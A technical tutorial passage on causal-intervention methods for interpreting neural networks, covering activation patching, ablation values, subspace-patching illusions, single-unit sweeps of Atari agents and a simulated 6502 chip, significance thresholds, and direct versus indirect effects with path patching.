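A resampled activation is by definition a value that the unit takes in play, but it may be inconsistent with the values of the other units. If one unit encodes the ball's position at one moment and another encodes its velocity at a different moment, later layers receive a combination that may be impossible in the game.

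A matched counterfactual reduces this mismatch. In Pong, the experimenter could restore a saved game, move the ball without moving the paddles, run the agent on the resulting screens and record the unit's activation. If the agent takes the last four screens as input, the experimenter has to shift the ball by the same amount in all four to keep its velocity unchanged.

The choice of counterfactual determines what an experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing a sentence about where the Colosseum is. Substituting activations from the same sentence about the Louvre reveals the units that process the landmark, while substituting activations from an Italian translation reveals those that process the language. In the Pong experiment, units that track only the paddles would show no effect because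 the paddles are in the same place in both versions.

It also matters which run receives the replacement. Suppose an agent fires only if an enemy is in line and the gun is loaded, and different units encode the two facts. In the original situation both are true, and in the altered one neither is. Putting either unit's altered value into the original run stops the agent from firing, so both units are necessary. Putting one unit's original value into the altered run doesn't make the agent fire, because the other condition is still false. If either fact were enough, replacing one value would not stop the agent from firing in the original run, but would make it fire in the altered run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure noising and the second denoising, and stress that they aren't symmetric.

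### States outside the normal range

Even when every individual value is normal, a combination of values can be abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose the normal states of two neurons fill a disk of radius $r$ around a center. One normal state is $(r, 0)$ from the center and another is $(0, r)$. Taking the first neuron's value from one state and the second neuron's from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is at a distance of

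$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

That is about 41 percent farther out than any normal state. They show that swapping enough values produces an abnormal state for nearly any shape. The exception is a box with its sides parallel to the neurons' axes, where every combination of values is normal. They also found abnormal states when they applied three common methods, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, to real networks.

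An abnormal state isn't necessarily a problem. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with $W\mathbf{v} = 0$ doesn't change that layer's result. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case pernicious when the change activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Whether a pernicious case matters depends on the claim being made. If J affects K only at values that J never reaches in play, there is still an edge from J to K under the definition used so far, but that edge doesn't explain how the agent normally plays.

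### How much the replacement changes the conclusion

The main comparisons of replacement values, from 2023 and 2024, used older language models, mostly versions of GPT-2 from 2019. They are the best evidence available on how much the choice of value affects results, but their exact figures may not apply to game-playing agents.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the subject of a factual sentence either with noise or with a matched counterfactual, for example by replacing one landmark with another. They then restored activations from the intact sentence to see which layers brought back the right answer. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with matched counterfactuals. In a second task, noise made one attention head appear to harm the model's performance, although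 earlier research had found that the head helps. The head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the mechanism Zhang and Nanda were trying to locate. They don't conclude that results from noise are generally false, and in some arithmetic tasks the matched counterfactuals gave the sharper peak.

An ablation is an intervention meant to remove a unit's contribution. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that it can reduce performance in two ways. It deletes information that the network needs, and it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To minimize the second effect, they choose the constant that does the least damage:

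$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M(X, a), M(X))\right]$$

$M(X)$ is the network's normal output, $M(X, a)$ is its output with the unit set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from various constants.

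Li and Janson tested this on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the one who receives something from the other. GPT-2 should supply that name. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as the mean. They conclude that the older methods mostly measure spoofing.

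The ranking of components also depended on the replacement value. Its rank correlation with the ranking from matched counterfactuals was 0.59 for zero, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.91 for the optimal constant. This agreement doesn't prove that the optimal constant is right, since matched counterfactuals aren't ground truth. The formula can also put $a^*$ outside the unit's normal range.

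The choice of replacement value also affects whether an entire graph seems correct. Researchers had earlier identified a circuit, a small part of the network, that they thought completed such sentences. They tested it by replacing everything outside the circuit with mean values and found that 87 percent of the network's preference for the right name remained. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with variations, such as replacing edges instead of nodes and resampling instead of taking the mean. Some versions gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full network did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

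There may be no single correct score. Consider a tiny network compiled from a written program, so its mechanism is known exactly. One edge carries only information about each character's position in the text, which is the same for every input. Resampling puts back the same information, so the edge appears unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information, and the network fails. Miller and colleagues found that three automatic methods recovered the graph perfectly when the researchers defined the correct graph using the same kind of replacement as the methods. A Pong agent could have a similar edge carrying the position of a wall that never moves. Whether that edge belongs in the graph depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the agent's general ability to play or its response to changes in the game.

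### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a direction can produce exactly the predicted result for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. A network with three hidden units can demonstrate it:

$$h = (x, 0, x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output $y$ always equals the input $x$. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while the second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

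Let the input be 1, so that $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and $y = 1$. For an input of 5, the activations are $(5, 0, 5)$. Suppose an analyst thinks the network stores its input along the diagonal direction of the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. To test this, the analyst replaces the component of $h$ along that direction with its value from the run with input 5, which means adding $(2, 2, 0)$. The patched state is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts. But the second unit is never active in a normal run. The patch activated it only because the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, differs between the two runs.

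One check is to replace the first two units completely with their values from the second run, 5 and 0. The state becomes $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1, because the dormant unit remains dormant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies this comparison to figures that Makelov and colleagues reported for GPT-2. Patching a misleading direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 percent, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. But patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location, so a mismatch suggests an illusion without proving one. The paper also mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that effects through such pathways can still be meaningful.

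Checking whether the patched state is unusually far from normal may not help. The difference between the two natural states in the example, $(4, 0, 4)$, is twice as long as the patch. Software still commonly relies on such distances. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score the output of language models, computes the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

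where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the normal activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. It flags a patched state if $D$ exceeds 2. For a single unit, $D$ is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. For a group of 100 units, a typical normal state has a $D$ of about 10, so a sensible threshold has to depend on the size of the group.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how well distance from normal states identifies interventions that succeed through such pathways. The planted units are inactive on every normal test sentence, so they don't affect the model's answers, but they can respond when an intervention pushes the network beyond its usual range. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Liu and Chen then scored each detection method by how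 often it ranked a success through a hidden pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, where guessing scores 0.5. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest normal state scored between 0.21 and 0.46. It never scored above 0.62 in either task.

Their own method records the normal range of each unit after the patched layer, using runs that end in the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while forcing those units to stay in range, and measures how much of the answer's advantage disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway took individual units out of range. On the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Forcing the later activations toward normal combinations improved the score in only some of these cases.

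Training makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen took models with the easily detected kind of pathway and trained a direction to produce the desired answer in the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. Hidden pathways seem much rarer in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one test, which deliberately excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. These figures leave out pathways whose units all stay in range, so the true numbers may be higher.

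### Matching the choices to the question

These are reasonable starting points for a game-playing agent:

| Question | Unit | Time step | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which game variables affect each other? | Bit for a flag, byte or pair of bytes for a number | Frame, or instruction if the order matters | A flipped bit, or another number that occurs in play |
| Does a RAM-reading agent use a variable? | The network's copy of that variable | One decision | Value from a matched saved game |
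| Which parts of an unfamiliar network matter? | Layers first, then channels or heads | Layer | Resampled activation, repeated with the mean |
| Where does the agent hold the ball's position? | Direction or sparse feature | Layer or tick | Matched counterfactual, compared with patching the whole layer |
| In what order do recurrent units act? | Neuron or channel | Tick | Matched counterfactual, for one tick only |
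| How well could the agent do without a unit? | Any | Every decision in the run | Optimal constant, or the mean if that is too expensive |

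## Changing one unit at a time and drawing the edges

Once the experimenter has chosen the units, the time step and the replacement values, the simplest way to recover the graph is to change each unit in turn and record what else changes.

### The procedure

A single-unit sweep has eight steps:

1. Stop the game at a chosen moment and save everything: the game, the agent's carried activations and the state of the random number generator.
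2. Run on for a fixed number of steps, called the window, and record every unit. This is the baseline run.
3. Restore the saved state.
4. Set one unit, J, to a replacement value.
5. Run on for the same window and record every unit again.
6. Subtract the baseline recording from the altered one.
7. Draw an edge from J to each unit whose difference exceeds a threshold.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for other replacement values and other units, then return to step 1 and choose another moment.

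The experimenter should mark any run in which the game crashes, because otherwise J will seem to affect almost everything.

In step 4, the experimenter can set J once or hold it at the new value. If the program recomputes J every frame, a value set once lasts only one frame. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, avoids this by constantly overwriting the bytes of any object it disables. Holding J makes a weak effect easier to detect but gives the change more time to spread through other units, so setting J once is usually better for drawing edges.

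Recordings can help decide which units to try first. *OCAtari* (2023) introduced software that lists the objects in an Atari game by reading the RAM. To find the right bytes, its developers had people and programs play while image processing tracked the objects on screen. They then compared the objects' positions with all 128 bytes of RAM. The software can also overwrite a byte, so they could change a promising byte and see what moved.

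In theory, a sweep doesn't need to include every unit. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) explains that changing all but one of the variables, one at a time, is enough to identify a causal graph, and that fewer interventions usually suffice. If two units, J and K, are correlated, a recording alone can't show whether the edge runs from J to K or from K to J, but changing J can. If K changes too, the edge runs from J to K. If it doesn't, the correlation must come from an edge from K to J, so there is no need to change K.

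This result assumes that the graph has no cycles, that no unrecorded variable affects several units, that influences never cancel exactly, and that the experimenter has unlimited data. A real sweep produces far less data, since it tries only a few replacement values at a few moments.

### A worked example: the paddle controller

Consider a simple program that moves a paddle toward a ball. The ball is in row $b = 7$ and the paddle is in row $p = 4$. A unit $d$ holds the difference between them, which is 3. At the next step, a memory unit $m$ takes the value of $d$, and the action $a$ takes its sign, where 1 moves the paddle to a higher row, −1 moves it to a lower row and 0 leaves it in place. One step later, a unit $u$ copies $m$:

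$$d_t = b_t - p_t \qquad m_{t+1} = d_t \qquad a_{t+1} = \operatorname{sign}(d_t) \qquad u_{t+2} = m_{t+1}$$

The experimenter changes $d$ for one step and compares the results with the baseline run:

| Run | $m$ after one step | $a$ after one step | $u$ after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $d = 3$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $do(d = 5)$ | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| $do(d = -3)$ | −3 | −1 | −3 |

Setting $d$ to 5 reveals the edge from $d$ to $m$ but misses the one from $d$ to $a$, because 3 and 5 have the same sign. Setting $d$ to −3 reveals both. The system has no noise, so repeating the first intervention would miss the same edge every time.

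If the rows run from 0 to 9, $d$ can be any integer from −9 to 9, which leaves 18 possible replacement values. Eight of them are positive and don't change the action, so a value picked at random misses the edge 44 percent of the time. Two independent picks both miss it 20 percent of the time, and three all miss it 9 percent of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know what $d$ represents could start with the lowest and highest values it takes in normal play, which here would include a negative one.

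The result also depends on when the experimenter intervenes. Suppose the experimenter moves the ball by one row instead of changing $d$ directly. With the paddle in row 4, moving the ball from row 7 to row 6 or 8 changes $d$ from 3 to 2 or 4, and the action stays the same. With the paddle in row 6, moving the ball from row 7 to row 6 changes $d$ from 1 to 0, and the paddle stops. A one-row move therefore reveals the ball's influence on the action only when the paddle is already close to the ball.

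The window can create the opposite error. If the experimenter records for two steps and draws an edge to everything that changes, the graph will have a direct edge from $d$ to $u$, even though $d$ affects $u$ only through $m$. A one-step window avoids this. Recording when each unit first differs from the baseline also helps. Here, $m$ and $a$ first differ after one step and $u$ after two. Every connection in this controller takes one step, so $u$ changes too late for a direct edge. When connections have different delays, timing isn't enough, and the experimenter needs further interventions to remove indirect edges.

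A window can also be too short. If $u$ copied $m$ only on every tenth step, a one-step window would usually miss that edge.

### Sweeping a microprocessor

Wang and Kording's transistor study was a large sweep of this kind, on a simulated MOS 6502 running three Atari games. They used the simulator from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which builds on the work of engineers who photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors. The simulator is deterministic, and an experimenter can change or record any transistor. But it runs at 1,000 clock cycles per second, which is too slow for anyone to play, and it doesn't include the joystick hardware. The games therefore run without a player, so the experiment maps the processor running a game rather than an agent playing one.

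Jonas and Kording had already lesioned every transistor, forcing each one on for a whole run and checking whether the game still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 200 that two games needed and 186 that only one needed. They warn against calling any of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that a particular game happens to use. Lesioning a transistor this way also doesn't show which other transistors it affects.

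Wang and Kording divided the recording into 320 periods of 128 half-clocks each, where a half-clock is half a tick of the processor's clock. The simulator updates the transistors several times within each half-clock as a change spreads through the wiring. Wang and Kording kept 30 updates per half-clock, repeating the final state when there were fewer and dropping any extra, so each transistor had a sequence of 3,840 states per period.

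Many transistors have identical sequences over a period. Wang and Kording removed these duplicates, which usually left 400 to 600 transistors. At the midpoint of each period, such as half-clock 64 of the first, they changed one transistor and recorded the others for one half-clock. They then restarted from the same point and changed the next transistor. They defined the effect of transistor $i$ on transistor $j$ in period $m$ as

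$$TCE_{i,j,m} = E\left[\,\left|x_{j,\,do(x_i = p),\,m} - x_{j,m}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $x_{j,m}$ is the sequence of states of $j$ in the baseline run, $x_{j,\,do(x_i=p),\,m}$ is its sequence after the experimenter sets $i$ to $p$, and $E$ is the average over the half-clock. If $j$ differs from the baseline in 6 of the 30 updates, and its states are 0 and 1, the effect is 0.2. Any effect above zero counts as an edge:

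$$A_{i,j,m} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } TCE_{i,j,m} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table of all the values $A_{i,j,m}$ for one period is called an adjacency matrix, and it is the graph in numerical form.

The first period had roughly 300 edges among 36,000 pairs. Most later periods had more distinct transistors but fewer edges, typically around 200 among 160,000 to 360,000 pairs, or roughly 0.1 percent. Every third period, however, the number of edges rose above 400.

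The effects of changing individual transistors varied just as much. At half-clock 960, changing transistor 134 affected nothing, although its wires lead to other transistors. Changing transistor 452 then affected a large part of the chip, because transistor 452 influences a transistor attached to a clock wire that synchronizes the other parts. But at half-clocks 704 and 832, changing it affected only a few transistors or almost none.

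Wang and Kording suspect that some of this variation comes from the console's picture chip, which exchanges signals with the processor at regular intervals. They left the chip out of the analysis and call it a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause. The chip can't create a false edge in the sweep by itself, because it is in the same state in the baseline and altered runs when the intervention begins. It can only determine which transistors are able to respond at that moment.

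The short window was meant to exclude indirect effects, but a change can pass through several transistors in 30 updates. Wang and Kording describe most of transistor 452's influence as indirect. Removing duplicates can also cause the sweep to miss effects, because two transistors with the same recorded sequence can have different effects and the sweep tests only the one that remains.

The sample of play is also small. The 320 periods together last 40,960 half-clocks, or 20,480 cycles, about one frame of an Atari game. The results cover this short time in detail but don't show how the graph changes over a whole game.

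### Finding the same edges from recordings

Wang and Kording used the edges from the sweep to test methods that see only the undisturbed recordings. Each method received the sequences of two transistors and scored how likely the first was to influence the second. They compared four standard methods:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely two sequences rise and fall together.
- Mutual information measures how much knowing one sequence reduces uncertainty about the other, including relationships that aren't linear.
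- Granger causality tests whether K's past and J's past together predict K better than K's past alone.
- VAR-LiNGAM fits linear equations that relate each sequence to recent values of both, and infers the direction of influence by assuming that the noise doesn't follow a normal distribution.

The fifth method was their own learned estimator, a transformer trained on pairs of sequences labeled with the results of the sweep. They trained it on half of the chip's transistors running Donkey Kong and tested it on the other half, in periods held out from training. They also tested it on Pitfall and Space Invaders without further training.

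A common measure for such tests is AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen causal pair higher than a randomly chosen non-causal one. AUROC can be misleading when edges are rare. Suppose a method recognizes 90 percent of the 300 causal pairs in the first period and accepts 10 percent of the 35,700 non-causal pairs. It will find 270 real edges and 3,570 false ones, so only 7 percent of the edges in its graph will be real. Wang and Kording therefore also reported AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of real edges among the accepted pairs as the method accepts more pairs. A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, but its AUPRC equals the share of pairs that are causal, which is under 0.01 here.

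| Method | AUROC, Donkey Kong | AUPRC, Donkey Kong | AUPRC, Pitfall | AUPRC, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Learned estimator | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The standard methods did much better than guessing, but a graph built from their scores would consist mostly of false edges. Correlation and mutual information can't distinguish J influencing K from K influencing J, because they give both the same score. The standard methods did worst from half-clock 512 to 640, a period with many more edges than the others. Their AUROC for Donkey Kong fell to between 0.58 and 0.65 in that period, compared with 0.93 for the learned estimator.

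The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard methods. Wang and Kording applied them to two transistors at a time because methods that consider the whole graph were too slow. Granger causality therefore could not correct for a third transistor driving both. The labels also record only what happens within one half-clock of the midpoint. If one transistor influences another early in the period but not at the midpoint, a method that detects this influence loses points for it. This second problem affects the learned estimator too, although it could learn from the labels which kinds of influence count.

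Some evidence suggests that the learned estimator uses the timing of events. When Wang and Kording shifted the affected transistor's sequence so that its changes came before those of its cause, the estimator no longer classified the pair as causal. But it needs plenty of labeled data. Its AUPRC was about 0.25 with a single period for training, and only 0.04 to 0.06 on simulated gene networks, where there were few known edges to learn from. It also tolerates only modest noise. On Donkey Kong, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the recordings reduced its AUPRC to 0.40. At 0.3 it was 0.12, hardly better than mutual information, and at 0.5 it was 0.04, well below correlation.

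So even the best method here doesn't replace interventions, though it could save work if an experimenter swept part of an agent and used the results to guess the rest.

Jonas and Kording had earlier applied Granger causality to the average activity of five regions of the chip. The method correctly showed that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

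Similar mistakes occur with agents. *Discovering Nonlinear Relations with Minimum Predictive Information Regularization* (2020) tested several methods on recordings of a trained agent playing Breakout. One method's output included four correct causal relations, but also false ones from the reward to the ball's height and to the bricks. The influence runs the other way, since the player gets points when the ball hits a brick. An intervention would reveal the error, because changing the score in a saved game would not affect the ball or the bricks.

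### Thresholds for continuous activations

A transistor in the simulation is either on or off, so any difference from the baseline is an effect. Activations in a neural network are floating-point numbers with many digits but limited precision. Wang and Kording acknowledge that a threshold of zero doesn't suit activations.

Two runs without any intervention can differ slightly because of rounding. Graphics processors sometimes add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the order can change the rounded result. On a typical computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. The experimenter can measure this variation by repeating the baseline run many times. The largest difference in a unit's value between repetitions is the minimum threshold for that unit.

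Another reason is that in a fully connected layer, changing one unit usually changes almost every unit in the next layer at least a little. A graph that includes all these effects says little more than the list of weights. To judge which effects are large, we can divide the change in K by its standard deviation $\sigma_K$ in normal play:

$$e_{JK} = \frac{\left|K^{do(J=v)} - K\right|}{\sigma_K}$$

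A change of 0.5 is large for a unit that normally varies by 0.2 and negligible for one that varies by 50. There is still no natural cutoff for drawing an edge. Wang and Kording suggest averaging the effect over periods or repeated measurements and estimating its size instead of deciding whether an edge exists. An experimenter who keeps the sizes can draw the graph at several cutoffs and see which edges appear at every one.

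Small effects on an agent's values can also change its action. If an agent assigns a value of 2.00 to moving left and 2.01 to moving right, raising the first value by 0.02 reverses its decision, so it helps to record the chosen action as well as the values.

A higher threshold produces fewer false edges but misses more real ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted both kinds of error for three automatic methods on small synthetic transformers whose graphs are known. Missed edges made up 72 to 81 percent of the errors, although the paper considers false edges the more serious problem in practice. The percentages may differ for a full sweep, which these methods don't carry out. Lowering the threshold can't recover every missed edge. It wouldn't have helped with the paddle controller, where the action didn't change at all, and it may not help if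 another unit holds the same information. In Pong, for example, *HackAtari* finds the enemy paddle's position in both byte 21 and byte 50.

### Random systems and false edges

Restoring the random number generator isn't always enough to give the baseline and altered runs the same random numbers. Suppose the intervention makes a new enemy appear, and the program draws a random number to place it. Every later draw then comes one place further along the sequence, and parts of the game that have nothing to do with J change as well. Giving each part of the program its own random number generator prevents this.

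Sometimes the experimenter can't control the randomness at all, and has to compare many runs with the intervention to many without it. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of K between runs. With $n$ runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Testing this many pairs can produce many false edges. If no unit in a 500-unit network influenced any other, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would produce about 12,475 edges among the 249,500 ordered pairs. If 0.1 percent of pairs are causal, as on the 6502, the network has only about 250 real edges.

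The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of pairs, which gives an allowed error rate of 0.00002 percent per pair. A difference then has to be about 5.2 standard errors from zero to count. For an even chance of detecting an effect half as large as $\sigma$, the experimenter needs about 216 runs with the intervention and 216 without. Interventions at the same moment can share baseline runs, but each needs its own 216 altered runs. With matched random numbers, a single pair of runs would be enough.

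Less strict corrections find more real edges but accept a known proportion of false ones. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists methods for testing thousands of neurons at once among the contributions statisticians could still make to neural network research.

Experimenters can also mislead themselves by adding runs until an effect seems significant, because random variation alone will sometimes push the difference past the threshold. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses this with uncertainty estimates that stay valid no matter when the experimenter stops, even if earlier results determine what to test next.

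*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a different check, which is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. When the paper did this for probing, a method for finding information in activations, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker. Units in a random network also influence each other, so an edge that a sweep finds in both networks isn't necessarily false. But if the trained agent's graph has no more structure than the graphs of random networks, it probably reveals little about what the agent has learned.

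### Merging graphs from different moments

A sweep at 100 moments produces 100 graphs, and there are several ways to combine them:

| Rule | What an edge means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any moment | J affected K at least once | False edges accumulate |
| Every moment | J always affected K | Occasional edges disappear |
| Share of moments | J affected K in, say, 12 of 100 moments | Depends on which moments the experimenter chose |
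| Average size | J's mean effect on K | Confuses rare, strong effects with frequent, weak ones |

The first rule is closest to the definition of an edge, and it works well in a deterministic system. In a noisy system, false edges accumulate even when the error rate is low. If each test has a 0.1 percent chance of creating a false edge, about 9.5 percent of the unconnected pairs will have one after being tested at 100 moments.

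A merged graph can also contain paths along which no influence ever passes. Suppose J affects K only while the ball is approaching, K affects L only while the ball is moving away, and K doesn't keep its value in between. Then J never affects L, but the merged graph still shows a path from J through K to L. Labeling each edge with the situations in which it was active prevents this misreading.

Rare edges are easy to miss. If an edge is active in 1 percent of moments, a random sample of 100 moments has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a 95 percent chance of including it requires about 300 moments. If the edge depends on a known event, such as the ball reaching the paddle, choosing moments when that event happens works better than random sampling.

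Recordings can suggest which moments to choose. *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* found that an Atari game's RAM changes very little from one step to the next, so for many games copying the current RAM predicts the next state well. A randomly chosen frame may therefore show few of the game's rules in action. Bytes that stay the same shouldn't all be skipped, though, because the program might recompute a byte in each frame and get the same result from unchanged inputs. Intervening on those inputs would reveal the edges.

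To see whether the merged graph depends on the choice of moments, the experimenter can divide them randomly into two groups and build a graph from each. This check is useful because *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how circuits found in neural networks can change substantially when researchers replace the test examples with others that represent the same concept. If the two graphs disagree, the sweep needs more moments, or the agent may work differently in different situations, in which case separate graphs would be more informative than a merged one.

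### The cost of a full sweep

The number of runs in a deterministic system is

$$R = M(1 + NV)$$

where $M$ is the number of moments, $N$ the number of units and $V$ the number of replacement values per unit. The 1 is for the baseline run. Flipping each of the eight bits of every byte of Atari RAM at 100 moments takes

$$128 \times 8 \times 100 = 102{,}400$$

perturbed runs, plus 100 baseline runs.

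How long this takes depends mainly on the window. At the 6,000 frames per second of Bellemare and colleagues' emulator, the perturbed runs would take:

| Window | Frames per run | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1 | 17 seconds |
| One second of play | 60 | 17 minutes |
| Five minutes of play | 18,000 | 3.6 days |

These figures leave out the time to restore saved games and run the agent's network. The runs don't depend on each other's results, so the experimenter can divide them among many processors.

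Even this sweep tests only 8 of the 255 other values a byte can have, because it flips one bit at a time. Testing all of them would take 3,264,000 perturbed runs. For a network with 10,000 units and two replacement values per unit, testing 100 moments would take 2 million runs.

With a limited number of runs, testing more moments is usually better than testing more values at each one. Suppose an edge is active in 5 percent of moments, half of the possible replacement values reveal it when it is active, and the experimenter has 100 runs for this unit. Testing one random value at each of 100 moments misses the edge about 8 percent of the time. Testing ten values at each of ten moments misses it about 60 percent of the time, because the edge is often inactive at all ten.

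## Separating direct influence, indirect influence and influence through the game

An edge from a single-unit sweep shows that changing J changes K, but not how. J may influence K directly or through other units of the agent. It may also influence K through the game, by changing an action that alters the game and a later screen.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a separate formula for each kind of influence. Let $j$ be J's value in the baseline run and $j'$ its replacement value. Let $Z$ be all the units between J and K, and $Z(j)$ their values when J is $j$. Let $K(j, z)$ be K's value when J is $j$ and those units have values $z$.

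| Effect | Formula | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $K(j', Z(j')) - K(j, Z(j))$ | Changes J and lets everything else respond |
| Controlled direct | $K(j', z) - K(j, z)$ | Changes J while holding $Z$ at a chosen value $z$ |
| Natural direct | $K(j', Z(j)) - K(j, Z(j))$ | Changes J while holding $Z$ at its baseline values |
| Natural indirect | $K(j, Z(j')) - K(j, Z(j))$ | Leaves J alone and gives $Z$ the values it would have if J had changed |

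Suppose that Z = 2J and K = 3J + Z, and that J rises from 1 to 2. K rises from 5 to 10, so the total effect is 5. If Z is held at 2, K rises only to 8, so the direct effect is 3. If J stays at 1 and Z is set to 4, K rises to 7, so the indirect effect is 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the system is linear.

In nonlinear systems, the direct and indirect effects often don't add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, yet the patient recovers when treated. The controlled direct effect depends on whether aspirin is held fixed as absent, which makes it zero, or as present, which makes it positive.

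A common shortcut is to measure the total and direct effects and call the difference the indirect effect, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes a matching decomposition that Robins and Greenland proposed in 1992. The two parts always add up to the total only because the indirect part includes everything that requires both routes. For Pearl's patient, the subtraction attributes the whole recovery to the aspirin.

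Natural effects are hard to measure in people because the experimenter would have to test the same patients with and without the treatment. The experimenter can do this with an agent by restoring the saved state.

### Path patching

The experimenter isolates a direct edge from J to K by changing J while holding every other unit that could relay the change to K at its baseline value. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes this as intervening on an edge instead of a node. K receives J's replacement value, while all other units still receive the original one.

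*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced this method, path patching, to study how GPT-2 completes the sentences about Mary and John. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a general recipe, which for an agent would go as follows:

1. Run the agent on the original situation and record every activation.
2. Run it on an altered situation and record every activation.
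3. Run it on the original situation again, with J at its value from step 2. Hold all later units at their values from step 1, except K, which the network recomputes.
4. Run it on the original situation once more, with K at its value from step 3, and let everything after K respond.

Comparing K in steps 1 and 3 shows whether there is a direct edge for this replacement value. Step 4 shows how much that edge matters for the agent's choice of action. *Circuit Component Reuse* works backward from the output, first finding the attention heads with the largest direct effect on it, then the heads that directly affect those, and so on.

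Path patching can distinguish structures that look the same when the experimenter patches whole units. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two such structures. In one, A affects the output C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A or B changes the output in both cases, but only the second has a direct edge from A to C.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single edges to whole paths. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to its own input:

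$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving every appearance its own copy produces

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The experimenter can now change $x_3$ alone, which tests the path through both layers and leaves the other three paths as they were.

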